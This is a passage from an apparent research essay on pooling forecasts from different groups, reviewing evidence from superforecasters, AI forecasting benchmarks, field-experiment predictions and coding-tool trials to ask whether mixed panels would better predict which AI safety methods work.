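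Choosing people by that record improved the pooled forecast a great deal. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) reports a Brier score of 0.146 for pooled superforecasters, about 25% lower than the 0.195 for pooled regular forecasters. That is a larger improvement than most schemes for weighting economists' forecasts could achieve. Selecting only superforecasters is an extreme form of weighting, since it gives zero weight to more than 98% of participants.

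Milder selection appears to add less. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) tested whether scoring the quality of people's written reasoning could show whose forecasts to keep. It compared pools of all thirty forecasts on a question with pools of the best twenty and the best ten. The median generally did better than the mean, and fewer selection methods improved on the median of all thirty than on the mean. A few extreme forecasts barely affect the median, so an organiser who uses it has less to gain from removing the people who make them.

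The people in that experiment had each answered at least five scored questions in the previous season. Safety researchers rarely have any scored forecasts, so an organiser would have to use records from elsewhere. Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament are a reason to be careful about that. Its superforecasters had earned their records in earlier tournaments on other subjects, and they were no better than the experts on the 38 settled questions. The Institute also found that the correlations between participants' accuracy on those questions and their estimates of risk by 2100 were all close to zero, so accuracy on short-run questions didn't favour either side of the long-run dispute.

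In the Good Judgment experiments, teamwork cut trained people's Brier score by about 18%. This is stronger evidence than the comparisons between superforecasters and everyone else, because the organisers assigned people to teams at random. In *Not So Fast*, the company Good Judgment argues that discussion and updating are an essential part of how superforecasters work. The company has an interest in that conclusion because it sells superforecasters' forecasts, but the randomised evidence supports it.

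That evidence comes from teams of volunteers who differed in many ways but were not recruited by profession. It supports letting the members of any panel talk, but it doesn't show whether six researchers and six engineers gain more from talking than twelve researchers do. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament did put two types of forecaster in the same discussion, but the discussion had little effect. The questions may explain the difference, because a geopolitical team learns within months whose arguments were good, while two groups debating the year 2100 get no such feedback. Questions about safety methods could be settled in weeks, so the geopolitical teams are the closer comparison.

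### Teams of social scientists

The best-known evidence for mixing disciplines comes from two tournaments in which social scientists forecast social change, described in *Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change* (Grossmann et al., 2023). Teams received past data on subjects such as life satisfaction, political polarisation and racial bias in the United States, then forecast monthly values for the next year. The first tournament had 86 teams. The second, six months later, had 120, and earlier entrants could update their forecasts using new data.

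On average, the social scientists' forecasts were no more accurate than the combined forecasts of 802 members of the public or simple statistical models such as the historical mean. Accuracy was higher among teams that had expertise in the subject, used simpler models, relied on past data or were interdisciplinary.

The result on interdisciplinary teams doesn't settle the question about mixed panels, because Grossmann and colleagues didn't assign people to teams. Scientists who seek out colleagues from other disciplines may also be more careful, more experienced with data or more willing to abandon a favourite theory, and any of these traits could make a team accurate regardless of its mix of disciplines. An interdisciplinary team also produces one forecast after working together, whereas a mixed panel can pool separate forecasts from people who never meet. The finding is a good reason to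 run the experiment with random assignment. The result on simple models is easier to apply, since individuals in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament also had trouble beating a trend line.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a monthly survey of forecasts about AI. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) compares the forecasts of experts, including computer scientists, economists and technologists, with the general public's. The survey also includes superforecasters. Its questions cover what AI will be able to do, how widely people will use it and what effects it will have.

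Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI who joined the panel in August 2025, compared some of its forecasts with what had happened by October 2026 (Todd 2026, *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). He concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress the most, and that AI experts underestimated it too, but by less.

| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
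| Best AI score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, in 2026 | 14% (median expert) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task, in human working time, that AI completes 80% of the time, by end of 2026 | 3 hours (most panellists) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI help, end of 2025 | 4% (most panellists) | 5.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

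The first forecast in the table comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, and the rest come from Todd's comparison. A model reached 33% on LiveCodeBench Pro soon after that survey closed, before the forecast year began. However, most forecasters correctly predicted that AI would not yet have large effects on economic output or employment.

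This is one panellist's selection of questions, and it lacks the Brier scores needed to compare groups properly. Todd also scored his own forecasts, which were more optimistic than most. Three of the five outcomes fell within his ranges, and in the other two AI progressed much faster than he had forecast.

His explanation for those misses is useful because it describes errors that people with different training could share. In early 2025, AI had been improving faster than its earlier trend for about a year, and nobody knew whether that would last. Many of his forecasts were about halfway between the old trend and the new one, and the new one continued. He also underestimated how much steady progress raises benchmark scores. Steady progress tends to multiply a low score, so going from 2% to 4% is as big a step as going from 10% to 20%. People in any profession who expect the same gain in percentage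 points each year will forecast too low.

A much larger group made a more striking error in December 2024, when more than 1,000 AI researchers who had published at leading conferences answered a survey about when AI would solve a famous open mathematics problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem. Their median answer was about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published a proposed AI solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems, and Todd notes that by October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems. With so many respondents, almost all of the error in the median must have been shared.

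Todd names only one group that tended to err the other way, the leaders of AI companies. They were slightly too optimistic, and events they expected in six months tended to take between six and eighteen. Adding them to a panel of superforecasters and academics would have cancelled out some of the error. But when two groups err in opposite directions, an equal mix beats the better group only if the other group's error is less than three times as large, and Todd describes the leaders' error as small and everyone else's as large. If he is right, an equal mix would have been less accurate than the leaders alone. The leaders also have a commercial interest in sounding confident, so few people in 2025 would have given them the most weight.

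*How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, by the research group Epoch AI, found that the median forecasts in a survey were close on most benchmarks. They were 20 points too low on Cybench, a test of computer-hacking skill, and too high on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing faults in software. Forecasters expected the top SWE-bench Verified score to rise from 72% to around 90%, but it ended near 80%. They had sensible reasons, including that companies train their models specifically to do well on that test. An error that comes from sensible shared reasoning is harder to spot in advance than one that comes from a shared lack of information.

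The closest thing to a mixed panel of safety experts and generalists took place on the forecasting site Metaculus in late 2019 and early 2020, when some of its top forecasters and AI safety experts answered questions about AI progress. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* compares their results with those of a later tournament, using a log score, which rewards placing a high probability on what happens. On questions about quantities, the mixed group averaged 1.766 and the later forecasters averaged 0.701, where higher is better. But the two tournaments had different questions, and the earlier ones, only 11 of which were about quantities, could have been easier. There are no separate scores for the safety experts and the generalists, so we also can't tell what either group contributed.

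### AI systems as another type of forecaster

An organiser can now add AI systems to a panel cheaply, so it matters how accurate they are and whether their errors differ from people's. The Forecasting Research Institute tracks the accuracy of AI systems with ForecastBench, which generates dataset questions automatically from records such as stock prices and economic statistics, and takes market questions from four public forecasting sites.

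In October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported a Brier score of 0.101 for the best model and 0.081 for the superforecasters' median forecast (lower is better). By July 2026, systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters, according to the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Cassi's system ranked above them on market questions, and 17 entries ranked above them on a preliminary list for dataset questions. The top systems often combine several forecasts themselves. In Cassi's, an ensemble of models makes forecasts, and another model reviews their reasoning to produce the final probability.

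The panel had not expected this so soon. The Institute asked its members when AI would beat ForecastBench's human baseline, and published their answers in February 2026. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2033. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* discusses these figures. The question may still be open, because matching the baseline isn't the same as beating it. If a system beats it in the next year or so, the superforecasters will have been the closest group, which is the reverse of how Todd ranks them on AI progress in general.

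The superforecasters' forecasts in the comparison date from 2024, and the Forecasting Research Institute estimates how they would do on newer questions with a statistical adjustment that becomes less reliable over time. It planned a new round with superforecasters for the autumn of 2026. Good Judgment also complains that the 2024 superforecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts, so they lacked the benefits of teamwork. In the models' favor, a reader commenting on the Institute's October post called it unfair to compare one model's forecast with a crowd's median. Both complaints imply that the panels being compared should be the same size and work under the same conditions, which also applies to mixed panels.

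Metaculus compares ten professional forecasters with many automated ones on the same new questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points a question, which is far from statistically significant. The gap was 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Professionals still took the top four places in the individual ranking.

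The bot results also show how weaker members can hurt a pool. A team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12.08 points, while the top ten alone were almost level with them. The other 264 bots added disagreement, but the loss in average accuracy outweighed it, as Romaniega's warning about variance would predict. Panels of human experts rarely have so many weak members, but an organiser who invites all staff could create one that does.

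#### Do AI systems add anything to a human crowd?

A forecaster improves a pool by making errors that differ from the other members' errors, so matching the superforecasters' score isn't enough to make a model useful in a pool. On market questions, ForecastBench gives the systems the current market price, which is itself a pooled human forecast. Good Judgment cites an earlier finding by the Institute that the forecasts of one model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was given. A model that nearly copies the crowd's forecast will score about as well as the crowd but add almost no new information.

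Dominus (2026), in *The copier line*, counted how many forecasters beat the price they had seen. Of the 527 that ForecastBench had tested by August 2026, 442 did worse, and none did reliably better after allowing for the number of comparisons. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest to doing so.

A forecaster who is less accurate than the market price can still add information to it if their errors differ enough from the market's. *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026), a preprint from a small group, Vaticinus Research, estimates how much forecasters add to the price across 25 rounds of ForecastBench between 2024 and 2026. The models added close to nothing to the price of a busy market, and newer, larger models added no more than older ones. In the one round with published human forecasts, superforecasters added more than ten times as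 much. This is the nearest available evidence on combining AI and human forecasts, and it suggests that AI systems add little on questions that a market has already priced. However, the human comparison rests on a single round, and the preprint covers frontier models rather than the specialised systems that now lead the ranking.

Good Judgment points to a similar pattern in a *Financial Times* test of forecasts about US interest rates. The AI system only matched the market, and it described one of its forecasts as relying heavily on market-based trackers. Good Judgment says superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on interest-rate decisions. The company favours combining superforecasters with AI, but describes its evidence from client work as a small sample.

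No prediction market covers a safety method that exists only inside one laboratory, so an AI model can't copy a market's forecast. It would have to base its forecast on the method's description, its test results, and what the model knows about similar methods. That might make its errors more independent of a human panel's, or the model might reproduce the optimism of the published papers in its training data and forecast much like another safety researcher.

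Predicting which safety methods work also involves a different kind of question. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, takes it as settled that AI forecasters equal or beat the best people on ordinary questions, and names conditional forecasts among the main remaining challenges. Ordinary questions are about whether an event will happen, while conditional questions, such as "Will deception fall by 40% if we train with method A?", are about what will happen if someone first does something else. A laboratory that tests two methods out of ten will learn the answers to only two of its ten questions. The tested methods will usually be the ones the panel liked best, so the record will show which of those failed but not which rejected methods would have worked.

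## Forecasts of field experiments by academics and practitioners

Researchers who run experiments on people's behaviour often avoid this problem, because they test every intervention the forecasters judged, including the ones nobody expected to work. The task also resembles the laboratory's. Someone designs an intervention, other people predict the size of its effect, and a randomised trial measures it. A few of these studies compare academics, who invent and study such interventions, with practitioners, who have to make them work in a real organisation. This comparison is the closest available analogy to one between safety researchers and engineers.

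*Predicting Social Science Results*, a review in progress by Evans, Toussaert and Imai, found 104 papers that had collected forecasts of research results, from more than 41,000 people in all. Seventy of the papers approached academic experts. One of the review's examples shows that forecasters from a single profession can share a large error. Researchers gave "lost" wallets to strangers around the world and recorded how many tried to return them. Economists predicted a rate of 69% whether the wallet held no money, $13 or $94, but the actual rates were 39%, 57% and 66%.

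### Predicting how hard people will work

*Predicting Experimental Results* (DellaVigna and Pope, 2017) is one of the most detailed comparisons of different kinds of forecaster. DellaVigna and Pope paid nearly 10,000 online workers to press the "a" and "b" keys in turn for ten minutes, scoring one point per pair, and gave each worker one of 18 versions of the instructions. Some versions offered workers money for points, while others offered a donation to the Red Cross or the chance to see how they ranked against other people. Forecasters saw the average score for three versions and predicted it for the other 15, with a cash prize for accuracy.

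The forecasters were 208 academics, mainly economists and psychologists who study behaviour, along with PhD students in economics, undergraduates, business students, and 762 workers from the same online platform. The online workers are the closest to practitioners because they knew the setting from working in it. The table gives the mean squared error of one person's forecasts and of the average forecast from different numbers of forecasters. The last column shows how well each full group's average forecast ranked the 15 versions, where 1 is a perfect ranking.

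| Group | One person | Five people | Twenty people | Whole group | Ranking, whole group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Academics | 49,822 | 20,081 | 14,430 | 12,606 | 0.83 |
| PhD students | 50,775 | 19,651 | 13,918 | 11,980 | 0.86 |
| Undergraduates | 60,271 | 20,104 | 12,207 | 9,769 | 0.87 |
| Business students | 69,855 | 24,763 | 16,199 | 13,334 | 0.71 |
| Online workers | 128,801 | 43,232 | 28,749 | 23,660 | 0.95 |

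Averaging forecasts made every group much more accurate. The academics' average forecast missed by 93 points on a typical score of about 1,940, while the average academic missed by 169, and 96% of academics did worse than the average forecast. On the version of the experiment that paid 4 cents per 100 points, two-thirds of the academics came closer than their average forecast did. But different people did well on different versions, and the average forecast did reasonably well on nearly all of them.

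The rows for academics and undergraduates show the pattern that Lamberson and Page predicted. One academic beats one undergraduate, five of each do equally well, and twenty undergraduates beat twenty academics. The formula for correlated forecasters explains this, because the academics' errors are more correlated. Their figures imply an error correlation of about 0.25, counting any bias they share, so a group of academics of any size is equivalent to at most about four independent forecasters. For undergraduates the correlation is about 0.16 and the limit is about six. Both limits are much higher than the 1.25 to 1.7 for economists forecasting growth and inflation, probably because a well-measured experiment has no equivalent of a surprise recession.

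DellaVigna and Pope compared the groups' averages with each other but did not include a mixed panel in that comparison. Based on the table, an equal mix of the academics' and undergraduates' averages would have had a squared error of at most 11,188, so it would have beaten the academics. It would have beaten the undergraduates only if the errors of the two averages had a correlation below about 0.75.

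Combining the groups' forecasts isn't guaranteed to help, because the groups tended to underestimate overall effort. Workers scored 1,941 on average over the 15 versions. The academics predicted 1,900, and the undergraduates, business students and online workers tended to go lower still. A quarter of the online workers guessed at least 200 points too low on average, perhaps because the sliders they used to enter forecasts started on the left.

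The academics underestimated eight of the nine versions that paid for performance, and overestimated five of the six that relied on something else, such as a gift, a comparison with other people or a request to try hard. This fits the hypothesis that researchers overrate the kind of intervention they find interesting, but the narrow range of their forecasts could also explain it. The forecasts varied only about half as much as the real scores, so they were bound to be too high for weak interventions and too low for strong ones, and the paid versions were mostly the strong ones.

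#### Which kinds of expertise helped

Almost no kind of academic expertise made forecasts more accurate. Full professors did slightly worse than assistant professors. Academics were no better at predicting the result of a version of the experiment if they had published on its topic or had used the online platform in their own research. Online workers who spent ten minutes on the experiment's key-pressing task before forecasting missed by 24 points more than those who spent the time on something unrelated.

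The academics forecast the overall level of effort more accurately, but they had no such advantage in ranking the versions, where the online workers' average did best, at 0.95. The workers' forecasts were too low overall, which hurts squared error but not ranking, so an organiser who scored only squared error would have dismissed the group whose forecasts were best for choosing which methods to test.

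DellaVigna and Pope also looked for good forecasters among the non-academics. The best predictor of accuracy was how close each person came on the version that paid 4 cents, whose result anyone could estimate from the results they had already seen for 1 cent and 10 cents. This predicted accuracy better than a list of publications did. They combined it with signs of effort and confidence to select the most promising fifth of the online workers. The average forecast of twenty such workers missed by 81 points, compared with 101 for twenty academics.

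### Nudges in journals and in government

A nudge is a small change in how someone presents a choice, such as a simpler letter or a reminder, that leaves the options and the costs almost unchanged. *RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2020) compares 126 randomised trials by two American "nudge units", which test such changes for federal agencies and city governments, with 26 trials from academic journals. The nudge units' trials covered 23 million people and had an average effect of 1.4 percentage points on outcomes such as the share of people who signed up for a savings plan, compared with 8.7 points in the journal trials.

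Before publishing the results, they asked 237 people to predict both averages. The medians for the government trials were:

| Forecasters | Predicted effect in government trials |
|---|---|
| Researchers who had never run a field experiment (86 people) | 5.0 points |
| Researchers who had run at least five (42 people) | 3.5 points |
| Practitioners in nudge units (28 people) | 1.95 points |
| All 237 | 4.0 points |
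| **Measured effect** | **1.4 points** |

Every group's median forecast was too high, so pooling could not cancel their errors, and the pooled forecast was much less accurate than the practitioners' own. An organiser who had only this result would conclude that adding academics' forecasts reduces accuracy.

On the journal trials, the practitioners were instead less accurate than the whole crowd. The median of all 237 forecasts was 6 points and the practitioners' median was 3.3, against a true average of 8.7. Both medians were again on the same side of the true value, this time too low. Averaged over the two questions, the whole crowd's median missed by 2.7 points and the practitioners' by 3.0. Two questions are too few to show that the mixed crowd was better, and the crowd was far from balanced, since only about one in eight of its members worked in a nudge unit. But the closest group changed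 with the subject, as it did between AI benchmarks and hydrogen costs in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament.

DellaVigna and Linos suggest that each group extrapolated from the trials it usually sees. Academics read journals, which give a misleading picture of typical results. DellaVigna and Linos estimate that researchers write up and publish trials without a significant result about a tenth as often as trials with one. The journal trials were also small, with a median of 484 people in each treatment group compared with 10,006 in the government trials. A small trial reaches significance only if its measured effect is large, so luck inflates the published effects. In the 2022 journal version, DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70% of the gap between the two sets of trials to this selection, and most of the rest to differences between the nudges themselves. For instance, government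 teams rely on letters and emails, while academics can more often approach people in person.

All the forecasters expected the government effects to be smaller than the journal effects, but none expected so large a gap. The journal effects were about six times as large, while the crowd forecast a ratio of 1.5 and the practitioners 1.7. If safety researchers and engineers both underestimate how much effects shrink from benchmark to production, averaging their forecasts will leave most of that error in place.

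### Picking the best intervention

The nudge practitioners knew the typical size of an effect, but this did not obviously help them tell good nudges from bad ones. Each person also saw three nudges, drawn at random from a set of 14, and predicted the effect of each. The median forecasts tended to be higher for nudges with larger measured effects, but the relationship was weak enough that it could have been due to chance. It was about as weak for experienced forecasters as for inexperienced ones. With only 14 nudges, the test could easily have missed a moderate ability to tell them apart.

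A much larger experiment on exercise had a similar result. Katherine Milkman and colleagues tested 54 interventions on 61,000 people to see which would increase gym visits (Collins, 2022, *Megastudy scepticism*). *Megastudies improve the impact of applied behavioural science* (2021) reports that 45% of the interventions significantly increased weekly visits, by 9% to 27%. The best one gave people tiny rewards for returning after a missed workout. Impartial judges failed to predict which interventions would be most effective.

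This result concerns the order of the interventions, so bracketing has little to do with it. A mixed panel could have done better only if its members had different information about which of the 54 ideas were good. The study's headline result doesn't separate the judges in a way that would show whether they did.

The failure is also weaker evidence against forecasters than it looks. An even split would give each intervention about 1,100 people, and when many interventions have similar effects, chance partly decides which comes first, which no forecaster can predict. Ranking 54 small variations on one theme is probably also harder than ranking the versions of the keyboard task, which ranged from asking people to try hard to paying them 80 cents. A laboratory's ten methods against deception could resemble either list. If they resemble the gym interventions, small tests of all ten would be a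 better use of money than a panel of forecasters.

### Doctors forecasting clinical trials

For *Principal investigators over-optimistically forecast scientific and operational outcomes for clinical trials* (2022), Benjamin, Hey and colleagues asked the lead researchers of newly registered trials how likely their own trial was to show a statistically significant benefit on its main measure. Across the 104 trials that had results, the average forecast was 60%, and 43% of the trials succeeded. The researchers' Brier score was 0.25, no better than saying 50% every time.

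The researchers were much worse at forecasting practical matters. On average, they gave their trials a 79% chance of recruiting enough patients and a 72% chance of finishing on time, but only 43% recruited enough and 13% finished on time. Their forecasts of on-time completion scored 0.52, while always stating the usual rate would have scored 0.14. Only about one in six of the researchers invited took part, and those who did may not be typical.

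The researchers' forecasts were poor as probabilities but fairly useful for ranking trials. In a random pair of one successful and one failed trial, the successful one had the higher forecast about 76% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

In The ASCO Post's *Ethical Considerations Before Launching a Clinical Cancer Trial*, a researcher discusses a second study, in which 137 oncologists each forecast the results of five cancer trials in their own specialty. On average they gave the trials a 34% chance of success, and 40% succeeded, so they were slightly too pessimistic. But they could not tell which trials would succeed. Individually they scored 0.29 (lower is better), and averaging their forecasts improved this only to 0.25. Forecasting the base rate would have scored 0.19.

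The lead researchers' forecasts tended to be too high and the oncologists' slightly too low, so a mixed panel could cancel some of the error. The two groups judged different trials, so their forecasts couldn't be pooled. If the same biases held for a single set of trials, an equal mix would be about 5 points too high, barely better than the oncologists alone, who were 6 points too low. Mixing might do more to improve the ranking of trials, which the lead researchers seem to be better at. However, their trials covered many diseases and stages of testing, and some kinds of trial succeed much more often than others. The oncologists judged five cancer trials in one specialty, which are harder to tell apart, so the lead researchers' apparent advantage may come partly from an easier task.

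Neither of these studies compared a mixed panel with each of its groups alone. *Human judgement forecasting of COVID-19 in the UK* did, although its volunteers predicted cases and deaths two weeks ahead, not the effect of an intervention. The median of everyone's forecasts scored better than the median of the non-experts and the median of the self-declared experts in infectious-disease modelling or related fields. For cases, the experts' error score was 6% worse than the combined crowd's.

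This result fits the case for mixed panels, but the combined crowd's larger size could also account for the whole gap. Typically 8 experts and 11 non-experts forecast each case, so the combined crowd was more than twice as large as the expert panel. If the experts' errors had a correlation of 0.25, as the academics' errors did in the keyboard study, a panel of 8 experts would have typical errors about 9% larger than a panel of 19.

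### AI coding tools

The field experiment most relevant to AI laboratories is *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR recruited 16 experienced programmers to complete 246 real tasks on large software projects that they had worked on for an average of five years. For each task, a simulated coin flip decided whether the programmer could use AI tools. When AI was allowed, most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were leading models at the time.

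The developers predicted how long each task would take with and without AI before it was randomly assigned to one of the two conditions. METR also asked experts in machine learning and in economics to predict the overall effect, gave them details of the study, and paid them up to $50 for accuracy. All three groups expected AI to save time, but tasks took 19% longer with it.

| Forecaster | Predicted time saved | Distance from the result |
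|---|---|---|
| Developers | 24% | 43 points |
| Machine-learning experts | 38% | 57 points |
| Economists | 39% | 58 points |
| Mean of the three groups | 34% | 53 points |

The mean of the three forecasts was 10 points worse than the developers' own forecast. All three forecasts missed in the same direction, and the best weighting would have given no weight to either group of experts. Extremizing the pooled forecast away from zero would have made it worse still. These results hold across METR's confidence interval for the slowdown, which runs from 2% to 39%, because the developers' forecast was closest for every value in that range.

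The people who knew the setting made the most accurate forecasts, as the nudge practitioners did with government trials, but they were still badly wrong. Doing the work did little to correct the developers' estimates, and after the study they thought AI had saved them 20% of their time. An engineer's impression that a safeguard is working could be just as unreliable if nobody tests the safeguard against a comparison group.

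The trial tests pooling on only one question, but it shows that three professions can make the same large mistake. All three groups overestimated how much AI would help with real work, whereas most forecasters of AI benchmark scores underestimated progress, so forecasting errors about AI do not all run in one direction.

#### Why the slowdown isn't a current estimate

The result applies to tools from the first half of 2025. METR began a larger experiment in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The following February, METR (2026) judged the new data unreliable for estimating the current effect of AI tools, mainly because developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. One developer did not finish any of the tasks randomly assigned to be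 done without AI.

METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put off more people. Developers who ran several AI agents at once found it hard to say how long any one task had taken.

In the raw data, tasks took 18% less time with AI for developers who returned from the first study, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. For new recruits the saving was 4%, and that interval also includes zero. Because the missing people and tasks were probably those that AI helped most, METR thinks the true saving was likely larger and AI tools were probably making developers faster by early 2026.

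If the true saving later rose to 30%, it would fall within the range of the three forecasts from 2025, and their mean of 34% would be closer to it than any single group's forecast. That would not make the forecasts correct, because the forecasters were asked about particular tools at a particular time. But a mixed panel can seem more or less useful as the technology changes, because the question did not specify a version.

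### What carries over to AI safety methods

Forecasting whether AI safety methods work is almost the same task as forecasting field experiments. Forecasters read a description of an intervention, perhaps with some early results, and predict an effect that a controlled comparison will measure. They will probably be too optimistic about safety methods too, at least when they predict how an idea will do in conditions they rarely see. Academics overestimated the effects of nudges in government, lead researchers overestimated the effects in their own trials, and three professions overestimated the effects of coding tools. But subtracting a fixed amount from every forecast would be risky, because some forecasts were too low. Academics' forecasts were slightly too low for the keyboard task, and the nudge forecasters' were too low for the journal trials.

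Selective publication probably also causes such optimism in AI safety, if researchers take their base rate from published methods. The nudge units did not have this problem because they kept a record of every trial, including the failures. An engineer who has seen many safeguards deployed might similarly remember the failures as well as the successes, and that experience would be a better reason to put engineers on a panel than their job title.

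Expertise may help more in predicting which AI safety methods work than it did in DellaVigna and Pope's study. They note that their keyboard task was artificial and that experts could have a larger advantage where institutional detail matters. Their academics also spent only about 21 minutes on the survey. A safety panel could spend a day reading code, logs and test results, and people who understand that material should gain more from it.

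Practitioners in AI have less time to learn from experience. The nudge units' trials ran from 2015 to 2019, and a letter reminding people to pay a bill works much the same way at the end of such a period as at the start. METR's two experiments began within about six months of each other, and by the second, the tools and users' habits had changed enough to spoil the design. An engineer's sense of what usually works may come from models the laboratory has since replaced.

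There are also fewer repeated trials of safety methods in deployment, the setting that matters. A laboratory could compare its forecasters' rankings on small models, where tests are easy to run. But nobody has the equivalent of 126 randomised trials of deployed safety methods, with the failures included. Collecting them may be difficult for a reason similar to the one METR met when developers refused to work without AI. A laboratory that believes in a safeguard may refuse to run part of its traffic without it, and will then have no comparison for checking the forecast.

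## Attempts to predict which AI methods perform better

Published benchmark results can partly replace those missing trials. They reveal little about how methods perform in deployment and leave out most failures, but there are thousands of them, and they show which of several methods performed best. An experimenter can describe two methods to a forecaster without giving the results and ask which did better.

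### Researchers against the published record

Wen and colleagues ran this test with 25 researchers and 45 pairs of language processing methods across five topics: alignment, reasoning, agents, long texts and efficiency. Five researchers judged each pair in their own topic, spending about nine minutes per pair. Wen and colleagues gave the same pairs to GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, after training it on 6,000 earlier pairs and connecting it to a search tool for older papers. The last column of the table gives the expected score for someone with no knowledge.

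| Forecaster | Pairs right | Score | Expected from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote of five researchers | 22 of 45 | 48.9% | 50% |
| Best researcher on each topic, chosen afterwards | 27 of 45 | 60.0% | about 69% |
| Trained model | 29 of 45 | 64.4% | 25% to 50% |

The 69% is high because choosing the best person afterwards selects for luck. With about nine pairs per topic, the luckiest of five people tossing coins would get about 6.2 right, or 69%, so the 60% is not evidence that even the best researchers had any skill on these pairs.

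The model was scored more strictly than the researchers. Its answer counted as correct only if it picked the better method with the two methods listed in either order. A model that guessed at random each time would pass 25% of the time, and one that stuck to an uninformed preference between the two methods would pass 50% of the time. The researchers had to be right only once, so the model's real advantage is probably larger than the table shows.

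However, 45 pairs are too few to estimate either accuracy precisely. The researchers' score has a standard error of $\sqrt{0.25/45}$, or 7.5 percentage points, so the true accuracy of such majority votes could plausibly be from 34% to 64%. For the model, the range is 50% to 78%. The model's lead of seven pairs is only about one and a half standard errors if the model's mistakes were unrelated to the researchers'. The 45 pairs also seem to have been harder than usual, because the same model was right on 77% of the full set of 1,585.

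Majority voting makes the result harder to interpret, because it magnifies small differences in individual accuracy. If five people vote independently and each is right with probability $p$, their majority is right with probability

$$\sum_{k=3}^{5}\binom{5}{k}p^k(1-p)^{5-k}.$$

This gives 59% for $p = 0.55$ and 41% for $p = 0.45$, both well inside the range from 34% to 64%. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether researchers have a little skill, which would make their votes worth collecting, or are slightly misled by attractive ideas, in which case a larger panel makes the predictions worse.

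#### How much the researchers agreed

On average, a researcher's answer matched the majority of their panel 75.1% of the time. Wen and colleagues note that this is close to how often reviewers agree about accepting conference papers. But each researcher's own vote helps determine the majority, which inflates the figure. Five people who voted by tossing coins would match their majority 68.75% of the time on average.

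Agreement of 75.1% corresponds to a correlation of about 0.18 between two researchers' mistakes, under a simple model in which researchers agree more on some pairs than on others. With so few pairs, the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.05 to 0.3. At 0.18, the majority of five people who are each right 55% of the time would be right 57% of the time, compared with 59% if their mistakes were independent.

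This correlation is unexpectedly low for people with the same training. It is lower than the roughly 0.25 for academics in the keyboard study, and much lower than the figures for economists. These researchers' errors were only weakly correlated, and their main problem was that they had almost no information about which method would win. Adding engineers would improve such a panel only if the engineers had some of that information.

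#### Why the study can't test mixing

All 25 participants were language-processing researchers, so the study can't compare or combine them with another group. Five of them judged the alignment pairs (at most twelve), and the published results don't separate alignment from the other topics.

A hypothetical example shows how adding engineers to a panel of researchers could improve its predictions. Suppose half of the pairs depend on theory and half on practical detail. Each researcher is right on 75% of the theoretical pairs and 35% of the practical ones, and the reverse is true for engineers, so everyone is right 55% of the time overall. A majority of five researchers is right on 90% of the theoretical pairs but only 24% of the practical ones, which averages 57%. A majority of three researchers and two engineers is right on 60%. The difference is larger in very large panels, where researchers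 alone would get every theoretical pair right and every practical pair wrong, while an even mix would get nearly every pair right.

With panels of five, though, the gain is only about 3 percentage points. An organiser would need about 3,000 pairs for an 80% chance of detecting it, nearly twice as many as the benchmark contains. If each panellist spent nine minutes on each pair, each panel would have to do about 2,300 hours of work.

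#### Votes lose confidence

The researchers chose a winner but did not give a probability, so a confident choice and a guess counted equally. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) suggests that scientists know which of their own predictions to trust. It asked 405 questions about recent experiments in physics, chemistry and biology, many of which required a number or a written answer. Experts were right about 20% of the time. They also rated how predictable each result was without running the experiment, and their accuracy rose from about 5% on the results they rated least predictable to about 80% on those they rated most predictable. The AI models tested were right on 14% to 26% of questions, and their accuracy stayed near 20% whatever rating they gave.

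If AI researchers know their own limits equally well, a panel that states probabilities could do better than the 48.9% suggests, because the few people who know something would carry more weight. It might also help to combine such people with a model that is more accurate on average but whose confidence doesn't show when it is likely to be wrong. Wen and colleagues found one sign that the model and the researchers make different mistakes, since the model was usually right when researchers favoured a complex idea that lost. They did not test a combination of the two.

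### Models trained on past results

Extra training on thousands of outcomes raised GPT-4.1's accuracy on the full set from 52% to 77%. Wen and colleagues describe the models without this training as no better than guessing, which is too harsh if those models often changed their answers when the order changed. Researchers get much less feedback than the trained models did, since they rarely learn how untried ideas would have done.

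In a May 2026 follow-up, *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan built a larger set of 11,488 pairs from public leaderboards, which rank methods by benchmark score. They trained a much smaller model, with 8 billion parameters, and tested it on 869 unseen pairs. It was right on 77.1%, compared with 61.1% for OpenAI's GPT-5 without special training. They also counted a pair as correct only if the model chose correctly in both orders. The study had no human comparison group.

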